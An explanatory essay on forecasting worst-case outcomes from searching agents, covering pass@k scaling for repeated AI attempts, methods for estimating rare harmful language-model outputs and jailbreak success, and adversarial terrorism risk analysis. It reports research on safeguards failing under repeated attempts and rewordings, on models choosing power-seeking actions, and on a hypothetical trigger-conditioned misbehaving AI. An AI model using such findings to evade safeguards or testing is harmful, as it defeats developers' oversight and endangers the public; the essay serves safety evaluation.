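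Leaving out options can only make an estimate of the maximum achievable outcome too low. Including plans that wouldn't work can make it too high, so a list of frightening ideas doesn't give a reliable lower bound either. Some limits hold whatever options are listed, such as the number of people alive, but they are usually too loose to be useful. For example, no house can get colder than absolute zero, but an eleventh-century householder couldn't have used that limit to predict anything about air conditioning.

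A searcher has fewer ways to surprise us in a closed game. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, and Arbital accepts that a superior intelligence may have no surprising moves left in a domain this simple. A novice can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it won't knock over the board. Yudkowsky points out that this depends on the program being unable to act outside the game. A tic-tac-toe program with internet access might pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

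Chess also has only three results, and everyone knows a win is the best, so predicting that Kasparov will do as well as possible means predicting that he will win. The maximum death toll of an attack is less familiar, and the attacker may not want to reach it anyway. If a competent assassin wants to kill one politician, the chess argument gives us reason to expect the politician's death, but not a massacre.

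When we don't know what an agent wants, we have to infer it from what the agent does, and it is easy to cheat by choosing a goal that fits the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so if we decide afterwards that somebody wanted exactly that sequence, we would credit them with 30 bits of optimization. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore requires a guess about an agent's aims to improve our predictions of later events by enough to justify the extra assumption. We can check a guess about a chess player against plenty of later games, but we may have no later events to check for a new kind of attacker.

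We can recognize a searcher's skill without knowing its ultimate goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables. We could infer that its builders were very capable and wanted to move electricity efficiently, but we would not know what they wanted the electricity for.

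## How does success grow when an AI system gets many attempts?

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, the best of k attempts is a success if any of them is. AI systems provide unusually good data on this case because researchers can run the same model on the same task thousands of times and count the successes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in several sets of math and programming problems. They measured coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

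One of the collections was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub. Each attempt is a whole working session in which the model reads and edits the code, and automatic tests are then run to check whether the repair works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model from 2024, resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined two stronger models, resolved 43%.

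Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of coverage often falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts k, so that −ln(coverage) ≈ a·k^(−b), with constants a and b. On SWE-bench Lite, the negative logarithm fell from 1.84 after one attempt to 0.58 after 250. A power law through these two points has b ≈ 0.21, so doubling the attempts lowers the negative logarithm by about 13%. This curve predicts 27% coverage after five attempts, fairly close to the measured 29.6%, and 65% after 1,000. When coverage is high, its negative logarithm nearly equals the unsolved share, so under this law the unsolved share also falls roughly as a power of k.

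The fit is not perfect. Brown and colleagues point out that one model's results on a set of formal proofs did not follow the curve closely. But the pattern turned up in many places, and models of different sizes from the same family had curves of much the same shape, except that the weaker ones needed some multiple of the attempts to get equally far. Repeated attempts to defeat the safeguards of AI models produced the same kind of curve, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

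### Each task follows one curve and the average follows another

Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that this curve is much flatter than simple probability would suggest. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k. With p = 10%, the chance of total failure is 35% after 10 attempts, 0.5% after 50 and 0.003% after 100. This decline is exponential because each attempt removes the same proportion of the remaining chance of failure. Under a power law, going from 100 attempts to 200 helps only as much, in proportion, as going from one to two.

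On each of 128 mathematics problems from Brown and colleagues' data, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, while the negative logarithm of the average success rate across problems fell as a power of the number of attempts.

The model's chance of failing every attempt at a given problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the share of problems left unsolved can fall slowly because the problems differ in difficulty. After k attempts, the model has probably solved any problem with a success rate per attempt well above 1/k and probably not solved any with a rate well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with success rates below about 1/k, which shrinks slowly if many problems are very hard.

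Schaeffer and colleagues prove two theorems that make this exact. Both concern the density of tasks at each single-attempt success rate p.

- If the density near p = 0 is approximately C·p^(b−1), with b and C positive, then for large k the negative logarithm of coverage is approximately C·Γ(b)·k^(−b). Here Γ is the gamma function, which is just a constant once b is fixed.
- If the negative logarithm of coverage is approximately A·k^(−b) for large k, then, under mild regularity conditions, the density near p = 0 must be approximately (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1).

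So the power law appears if and only if the density behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. This is because, for small p, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the unsolved share is roughly the integral of C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) over p. Substituting z = kp turns this into C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ(b) is the standard gamma integral.

The density is level near zero if b is 1, but if b is less than 1, tasks cluster near zero and progress is slower. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had reached the same power law by assuming a particular family of distributions, and found that b was typically about 0.35 in Brown and colleagues' data. At that value, halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 720 times as many.

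Levi also showed that a different assumption fits the same curves, namely that all tasks are equally hard but attempts resemble each other, so each new attempt adds less than the one before. In one version, 100 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and 10,000 to about 199. We can't tell from the average curve alone which explanation is right. However, Brown and colleagues started every attempt afresh from the same prompt, so attempts at any one task were independent by design. That favours differences between tasks as the explanation of their results. If a person tries a hundred variants of one idea, though, each attempt could add less because it resembles the earlier ones.

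In tests, the safeguards of one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, failed much faster as attempts increased than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request in the test set succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the average down. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper about training language models, states the general rule that if very hard tasks become rare fast enough as the success rate per attempt, p, approaches zero, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of the number of attempts, k. For example, if no task has a success rate below 1%, at most about 0.004% of tasks remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

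It is unclear how often the power law holds outside such tests. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that it appears partly because people design benchmarks to include a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. Nobody designs an attacker's possible plans to have such a spread, so the value of b from mathematics problems, or the power law itself, may not apply to them.

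### The same average, three different curves

Suppose success rates follow a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, whose density is 0.5·p^(−0.5). Then a tenth of the tasks have a success rate below 1%, and a hundredth have one below 0.01%. The average success rate is one-third. Since b = 0.5, C = 0.5 and Γ(0.5) is about 1.77, by the theorem, the unsolved share after k attempts is about 0.886/√k. This gives 8.9% after 100 attempts (the exact figure is 8.8%) and 0.89% after 10,000.

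The table compares this with two other sets of tasks that have the same average success rate. In one, the system has a one-third chance of success on every task. In the other, it always succeeds on a third of the tasks and never on the rest.

| Attempts per task | Unsolved if every task has a one-third chance | Unsolved with Beta(0.5, 1) | Unsolved if a third always succeed and the rest never do |
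|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27.0% | 66.7% |
| 100 | practically none | 8.8% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 2.8% | 66.7% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 0.89% | 66.7% |

With a single attempt per task, the success rate is 33.3% in all three cases, so we cannot tell whether 100 attempts would solve almost every task or no additional ones. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) makes the general point that n attempts per task determine only n moments of the distribution of success rates. (The first moment is the average, the second is the average of the squares, and so on.) For more than n attempts, the data determine only a range for coverage, unless one assumes a shape for the distribution.

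Fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes is also risky. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that power laws typically hold only for large k, because a faster-falling term can dominate at first. Suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 0.6/k + 0.05/k^0.2. It falls from 65% after one attempt to 9.2% after ten. Extending that trend would give about 0.03% after 10,000 attempts, but the formula gives 0.8%, about thirty times as much. In this example, the early attempts mostly solve the easy tasks, so they reveal little about the hard ones.

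### Spending a fixed budget across many tasks

So far every task has received the same number of attempts. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) ask how many tasks a model can complete when it has a fixed total number of attempts to divide among them. One obvious method is to keep trying one task until the model completes it, then start the next. If b is below 1, the average number of attempts a task needs is infinite, so the model eventually reaches a nearly impossible task and uses most of its attempts there. The number of completed tasks then grows only as the total number of attempts to the power b.

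Their alternative is to try each task once, set aside the completed ones, and repeat with the rest. They prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts completes more tasks on average. While many tasks remain untried, the number completed grows in proportion to the budget.

In the Beta(0.5, 1) example with 1,000 tasks, three rounds of the alternative method use 2,200 attempts on average and complete about 540 tasks, while working on each task until it succeeds completes only about 33 with the same number of attempts. The difference was smaller in real tests but still large. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, a small Llama model solved 81% after one round of the alternative method, compared with 34% when it used the same number of attempts to work on each problem until it succeeded. On SWE-bench Lite, the alternative method solved the same share of tasks with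 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

Moving on works because failures are evidence that a task is hard. In the Beta example, the average chance of success on the next attempt starts at 1 in 3. It is 1 in 23 among tasks that have failed ten times, and 1 in 203 among those that have failed a hundred times. The average falls because the easy tasks have been solved and dropped out, even though no task has become harder.

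The best way to use attempts therefore depends on whether the searcher cares which task succeeds. If it needs one particular task and knows nothing about its difficulty, all 100 attempts fail 8.8% of the time in the Beta example. If any success will do, it can try 100 different tasks once each, and the chance that all of them fail is (2/3)^100, or about 2 in a billion billion. The flat average curve applies to a thief who wants one particular painting, but a thief who would be happy with any painting from any museum does much better than that curve suggests if he can keep trying without getting caught.

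### Sixty-eight open problems

These experiments used problems with known answers and mostly used fairly weak models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a harder test, in which AI systems try to settle 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of which were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so there is very little doubt about which attempts succeed.

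In the official run, each of five models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups.

| | Fixed-budget run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that Astra solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Computing cost | about $20,000 | over $220,000 |
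| Cost per solved problem | about $10,000 | over $44,000 |

Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. This looks like the diminishing returns we would expect if the problems varied widely in difficulty, and the results for individual problems are consistent with this. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. Of the other 63 problems, Epoch AI tried 56 between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed.

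But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more attempts, because the extra attempts also had larger budgets. The cheapest solutions to the three additional problems cost $363, $405 and $617, all above the official run's $300 limit. Astra found the $405 solution during the official run, but Epoch AI had initially metered its spending at roughly half the true prices, so the attempt continued past the limit and Epoch AI later excluded the result. Repeating the official run many times with a strict $300 limit might therefore have solved no additional problems. Repetition may have helped at the larger budgets, since two of the problems were each solved in only one of three attempts, but three attempts with varying set-ups are weak evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom call these extra attempts unsystematic and would like to see tests that vary the budget and the number of attempts separately.

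We also shouldn't read too much into the 172 failures. A problem with a 20% chance of being solved on each attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time. Other searchers may also have better odds. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. So 12 of the 63 problems Astra had not solved in the September results had solutions less than two months later. When one system fails repeatedly, we learn something about how it will do with more attempts, but much less about what a different system could do.

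### What success rates leave open

More attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one, but only if each attempt has some chance of succeeding. Brown and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia family, which are small and old by current standards, on competitive programming problems. None of the models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, one of the smallest Pythia models solved 0.27% of the problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

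A language model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem if it kept trying, but this matters little in practice if the expected wait is longer than the age of the universe. We can't easily distinguish a model with such a negligible chance of success from one with a modest chance, because 10,000 failures on a problem rule out (with 95% confidence) only success rates above about 3 in 10,000. An actor who can make a million attempts might still succeed.

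High coverage can also exaggerate what a model can do. The mathematics test checked only the final answer, and a weak model with 10,000 guesses may reach the right answer by luck. Brown and colleagues examined the reasoning behind 105 correct answers from a stronger model on easier problems and found it valid in over 90% of cases, but that may not hold for the small Pythia model. Coverage also counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which of the 10,000 answers was right.

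In all of these experiments, the model could fail without consequences and try again under the same conditions, so the curves describe the search before acting, which Demski calls selection, and not the action itself. The curves may understate what such a search can achieve, because Brown and colleagues kept the attempts separate, so the models could not learn from earlier failures. However, in preliminary experiments, Meir and colleagues found that showing a model its previous wrong answer worked less well than their method of moving on and returning later with a fresh attempt.

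For questions about harm, coverage's largest gap is that it measures whether a fixed task gets done, not how large an outcome becomes. Like rank, it doesn't determine how high scores in the tail go. Suppose the task is to find a plan that scores above 10, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The coverage curve is then the same however the scores above 10 are distributed, but the best of 10,000 attempts averages about 21 if scores follow an exponential distribution and about 177 if they follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a = 2.

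## Can the worst case be forecast from a small sample?

Developers who test a language model before release might try a thousand harmful requests, while the public may send the released model billions of queries. If all thousand test queries fail, the developers still want to know how well the most effective of the next hundred thousand will do. This is a question about the best of n draws from a distribution nobody has written down. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose estimating its upper tail from the test queries themselves. (Erik Jones is an AI researcher at Anthropic, not the economist who wrote about recipes.)

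Each query, like each task in the repeated-attempt experiments, has its own chance of success per try, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. If a thousand queries all fail, a pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish them, but their probabilities may range from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, and their spread is evidence about the tail.

### A line through the ten worst queries

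The method has four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of its rank divided by m. The highest score has a rank share of 1/m, the second highest 2/m, and so on.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

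Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and the tenth worst once in a million. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fit the line to these two points only. The exponent of ten falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the share of queries at least that bad falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. On this line, it falls by a third again with every further factor of ten. The forecast success rate for the worst query is then about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. In general, if the worst of n queries succeeds with probability p, −ln p falls as a power of n, the same form as the power law for coverage.

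Jones and colleagues justify the line with extreme value theory. If the highest of n scores approaches a Gumbel distribution as n grows, the logarithm of the share of scores above a given value should be nearly linear in that value far out in the tail. But the tail can still curve for distributions in the Gumbel class, such as the bell curve. If the scores followed a bell curve, a line through the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 points would put the 1-in-100,000 score 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the true value is 4.3.

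The forecast also depends heavily on which queries are in the test set. Even if the tail is straight, a slope estimated from ten points has a standard error of roughly 30%. In the example, an error of that size would move the forecast for 100,000 queries to 0.5% or 4%.

### How good the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model responds to it with one particular harmful answer. They used this measure because it takes a single pass through the model, while measuring success by repeated sampling would have taken too much compute.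 They compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all m scores in the test set.

The line's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), and the baseline's was 2.4 (a factor of about 250). With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the line's error fell from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the baseline's barely changed. The line underestimated the true value in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

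The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities, and the average error in absolute terms was below two percentage points. Still, a developer who relies on a single forecast could be badly wrong.

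Jones and colleagues also forecast other quantities. They used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, when given various system prompts (a developer's standing instructions).

| Quantity forecast | Average error of the line, in orders of magnitude | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
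| Harmful information: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: chance that at least one output is the harmful answer (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability for any system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The baseline is least accurate when forecasting shares because a modest error in the height of the tail causes a very large error in how many queries exceed a fixed level.

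In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly and counted any answer containing a key term. Their forecast for the worst query was off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. When no test query had elicited such an answer more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast exceeded one-half in 75% of cases. This test covered at most 10,000 queries, and none of the experiments came near the billions that a popular model receives.

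### Importance sampling

Measuring elicitation probabilities is the compute-intensive step, because a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs will usually not appear in a sample of 500. Importance sampling needs fewer outputs because it draws them from a second model that misbehaves more often. It then weights each bad output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. The average weight, counting harmless outputs as zero, estimates how often the original model misbehaves.

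*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) builds the second model by adding a fixed vector to the original model's internal activations to steer it towards harmful answers. Blending the two models' predictions, or having the original model finish answers that the steered one began, keeps the two models close. On 313 harmful requests and five fairly small open models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most predictable answer, but answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples.

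The estimate is correct on average, but a single run can miss the main danger if the second model rarely produces the original model's most likely failure. Suppose the original model produces failure A once in 100,000 outputs and failure B once in 10,000, while the second model produces A half the time and B once in a million outputs. A run of 500 samples from the second model will almost certainly include A but not B, and will put the total risk at about an eleventh of its true value. About one run in 2,000 will include B and give an estimate of around 20%, and these rare overestimates make the average correct.

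In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) checked how closely such second models reproduce the original's failures. They collected a billion responses from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and labelled them for simple behaviours such as profanity, with probabilities down to 1 in 100,000. No method they tried reproduced the real failures closely with little compute. Steering and purpose-written prompts stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, and training on the model's real failures did as well only after about a million. One steered sample was a string of broken words, whereas the original model's profanity came in ordinary sentences. Second models that matched the real failures more closely also gave more accurate importance-sampling estimates, so Angell and colleagues' savings may not carry over to every behaviour.

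Other methods published in 2026 don't need a second model that misbehaves. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards half-written answers that look likely to end badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive sampling to internal activations, partly because text is discrete and so hard to adjust in small steps.

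In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme replies using only a model's replies. They send 1,000 random prompts and keep the tenth that produce the most extreme replies. They then make variations of those prompts, reject any whose replies fall below the cutoff for that tenth, and repeat the process. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one-tenth. After 3,700 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6, they put the probability of a runaway reply of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments) at about 1 in 3,000. At that rate, 3,700 ordinary samples would include about one such reply on average.

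### When later queries differ from the sample

All these methods measure risk under a chosen distribution of queries, or for one fixed query. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they ensured this in their experiments by drawing both from one pool. They simulate adversaries who do not learn from earlier queries, but acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

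Angell and colleagues also tested forecasts on unseen queries. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, put a random 30% of the 7,725 queries in the test set, and forecast the worst risk among the rest. The forecasts were close, but this was an easy test. The unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and if the split ignored which request each rewording came from, practically every request appeared in both sets.

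The choice of distribution can matter more than the sampling method. Eshra and colleagues generate random prompts using another language model's vocabulary, and their estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude when they switched that model. They warn against reading the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

An adaptive searcher deliberately changes the distribution of queries. In the earlier example, the worst test query succeeds once in 10,000 tries. Suppose an attacker rewords this query 25 times, keeps the best version, and repeats the process, and each round improves the query as much as a tenfold larger random sample would. After three rounds, or 75 queries, the attacker has a query that works 6.5% of the time, which the line predicts only for a million queries. The tenfold figure is invented, but Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone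 can have a larger effect. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was below one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which was an attempt to get around the model's safeguards.

The extrapolation can also fail when the distribution stays the same, because a rare kind of query may be missing from the sample. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, in which case the ten highest scores carry no information about the trick. Yet the trick is almost certain to appear among 100,000 later queries. The far tail then consists of different queries from the part of the tail that the developers measured. An attacker who already knows the trick can use it on the first query.

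### Putting search into the evaluation

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the testers had. It suggests treating a red team, the people or programs that attack a model during testing, as a process that produces inputs. Developers would then estimate the chance that this process succeeds, even if it has failed every time so far.

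Developers could also fit the line to whole searches. They could run 1,000 separate attacks of 100 queries each, let every attacker learn from earlier failures, and record the highest elicitation probability each attack reaches. Extending the line would then give a forecast for 100,000 such attacks. The evaluation would need a hundred times as many queries, and the forecast would still be little help in predicting the results of an attacker who makes 10,000 queries or learns from other people's attacks.

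Developers can also use forecasts to compare searchers. Jones and colleagues used theirs to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a stronger one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time.

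Another approach is to optimize directly for the worst query during testing. Jones and colleagues note that this can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input. They also suggest refitting the line to real queries after release. That should help if attackers improve gradually, but less if the first use of a new method does the damage.

More testing can't cover every input. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of an AI system that misbehaves only after it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't produce that input, however many queries they try.

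### From queries to attacks

An analyst can apply the same fit to real-world harm, with attacks in place of queries. If deaths per attack have a Pareto tail, the logarithm of the share of attacks above a given toll falls linearly with the logarithm of the toll. The analyst could fit a line to the ten deadliest attacks and extend it, much as Jones and colleagues do.

An analyst studying attacks would have less information than a developer, who can repeat a failed query thousands of times to see how close it came to succeeding. Nobody can rerun a failed attack, so a plot that would have killed a thousand people if a detonator had worked is recorded as zero deaths.

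The fit also works only if the sample contains the kind of option that attackers will choose. Data on a thousand arson attacks on single buildings may support a reasonable forecast of the worst of the next ten thousand such attacks, but not of the deaths if an arsonist lights a forest above a town during a drought. If the data also include a few dozen forest fires, the analyst can fit those separately and ask what would happen if more arsonists chose forests. If they include none, the analyst has to estimate the death toll from other information, such as how fires spread and how many people live nearby.

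## Is an attacker who chooses a different kind of risk from an earthquake?

To estimate the risk from earthquakes, analysts multiply the probability of each possible earthquake by the damage it would do. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used much the same method for biological terrorism, and treated each decision a terrorist might make as a random event. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker might move to the next city when the first one reinforces its buildings. Risk analysts argued for years about whether the DHS method made sense, mostly disagreeing about how much this difference matters and whether probabilities can account for it.

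### The 2006 assessment

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how DHS ranked 28 biological agents by risk, to help the government decide which defences to pay for. An event tree laid out possible sequences of events, from the decision to attack to the death toll, with a branch for each target or agent that terrorists might choose. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for the branches, and computer models estimated the casualties. To get the expected toll of a scenario, DHS multiplied the probabilities along its path by the number of deaths at the end.

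A committee of the US National Academies' National Research Council, chaired by Parnell, reviewed the assessment at the department's request. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, gives the main objection: the tree treated deliberate choices as random events, with probabilities that the committee thought didn't depend on how much harm each choice would do. The committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected this and other faults.

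Parnell and colleagues illustrate the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and planes as its weapon. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, so analysts would have dismissed the threat. But a tree with many branches divides the probability among many scenarios, so the product for one scenario can be small and the total still right.

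The average will be wrong if the probabilities don't fit the attacker. Equal probabilities for the original ten options give the right average for an attacker who picks at random, but a far too low one for an attacker who can identify the deadliest option and wants to use it. Experts who understood the second attacker would have put nearly all the probability on that option.

In its response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that its probabilities already allowed for an intelligent opponent, because intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving them. One committee member had defended this idea at a meeting in 2007. In *Review of BTRA Modeling*, a memo that the committee printed with its own report, Washburn (2008) mentions that DHS adjusted the experts' inputs on the choice of agent with formulas that included lethality. This gives the department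 some support, and the committee's claim that the probabilities were independent of the consequences therefore looks too strong.

Washburn still thought the procedure was poor. DHS had asked experts about the "known preferences of terrorists", and some may not have realised that they were being asked for a probability. If an expert had already allowed for lethality, the formulas might also count it a second time. Overall, he thought the method was not yet rigorous, though he called the report a remarkable accomplishment given the size of the task and the time available.

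The committee wanted to replace the terrorists' random branches with decisions. At each decision, the model would select the option with the most expected damage, so the attacker's choice would be calculated rather than guessed in advance. DHS objected that terrorists don't know which early choices will lead to the most deaths. Even the US government, after a decade of building models, couldn't always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists expect, and nobody has good data on those.

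This is a fair objection to assuming that attackers always find the worst option. However, an expert who puts a probability on a terrorist's choice also has to guess what the terrorist expects, and that guess is harder to check when the expert reports only a single number. DHS added that a simpler analysis run in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. That is only modest reassurance, because two methods can agree even if neither predicts what attackers will do.

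### Probabilities that change with the defences

In a 2010 article in *Risk Analysis*, Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and three colleagues defended the use of probabilities. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural or engineered hazards in this respect. Brown and Cox (2011) quote and attack this argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Both sides were defending earlier positions. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had written a technical note that DHS attached to its response, and Gerald Brown (not the Brown of the repeated-attempt experiments) had sat on the review committee.

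The defence seems right in principle. If we don't know what someone will do, we can give each possibility a probability, as we would for an earthquake. But a defender needs a separate set of probabilities for each option it is considering, because what an attacker does can depend on which option the defender chooses. A town can use the same probability of a storm whether or not it builds a sea wall, but a government considering a vaccine has to ask what attackers would do if it had the vaccine and if it didn't.

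*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) compares the two kinds of analysis on this basis. Natural and engineering hazards are uncertain, but terrorists and hostile states can also observe a defender's vulnerabilities and adapt their plans. To see how adaptation can change a ranking of risks, suppose attackers have three plans and the defender can buy a vaccine that works only against plan Z.

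| Plan | Experts' probability | Deaths without vaccine | Probability × deaths | Deaths with vaccine | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Y | 30% | 150 | 45 | 150 | 45 |
| Z | 10% | 900 | 90 | 120 | 12 |

With fixed probabilities, Z is the greatest risk at first, and X is the greatest after the defender buys the vaccine. An attacker who wants the most deaths and knows these figures also starts with Z, so the vaccine is the best first purchase in both models. But after the defender buys it, the attacker switches to Y, which ranked last under the fixed probabilities. If the defender follows the table and spends the next part of the budget on X, that spending saves nobody from this attacker.

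DHS also reported each agent's risk as a share of the total. Washburn criticised this for destroying information that decision makers need. In the example, X's share rises from 31% to 51% when the defender buys the vaccine, though X has become no more dangerous. The share rises because the total falls from 195 to 117, which a list of shares doesn't show.

Attackers can change their effort as well as their target. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) uses a game-theory model to show that better defences can raise or lower an attacker's effort. He may try harder to make up for a lower chance of success, or try less because attacking has become less worthwhile. Money spent on defence can therefore achieve more or less than it would against a hazard of fixed strength, which affects how much the government should spend on natural disasters instead.

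Past success rates can mislead for a similar reason. In one of Brown and Cox's invented examples, 46% of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of 1,011 type B attacks. Elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers most of the B attacks, but both groups succeeded more often with B. The elite succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while the others succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. If defenders improve the defences against A because of its higher overall rate, and this pushes everybody to B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%, assuming each group's success rate with B stays the same.

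Publishing a ranking of attacks can even make it wrong. Suppose analysts rank five attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who has read the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders will be ready, and the bottom two, because they are probably too difficult. Brown and Cox point out that he will then choose the third attack, whichever it is. The two attacks ranked most likely will therefore never happen.

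### An attacker who does research first

Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can also learn things the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Both sides know at the start that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so he picks whichever plan is more likely to work.

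If the attacker learns nothing more, he chooses B. Guarding B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while guarding both saves 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000), so the defender should guard B.

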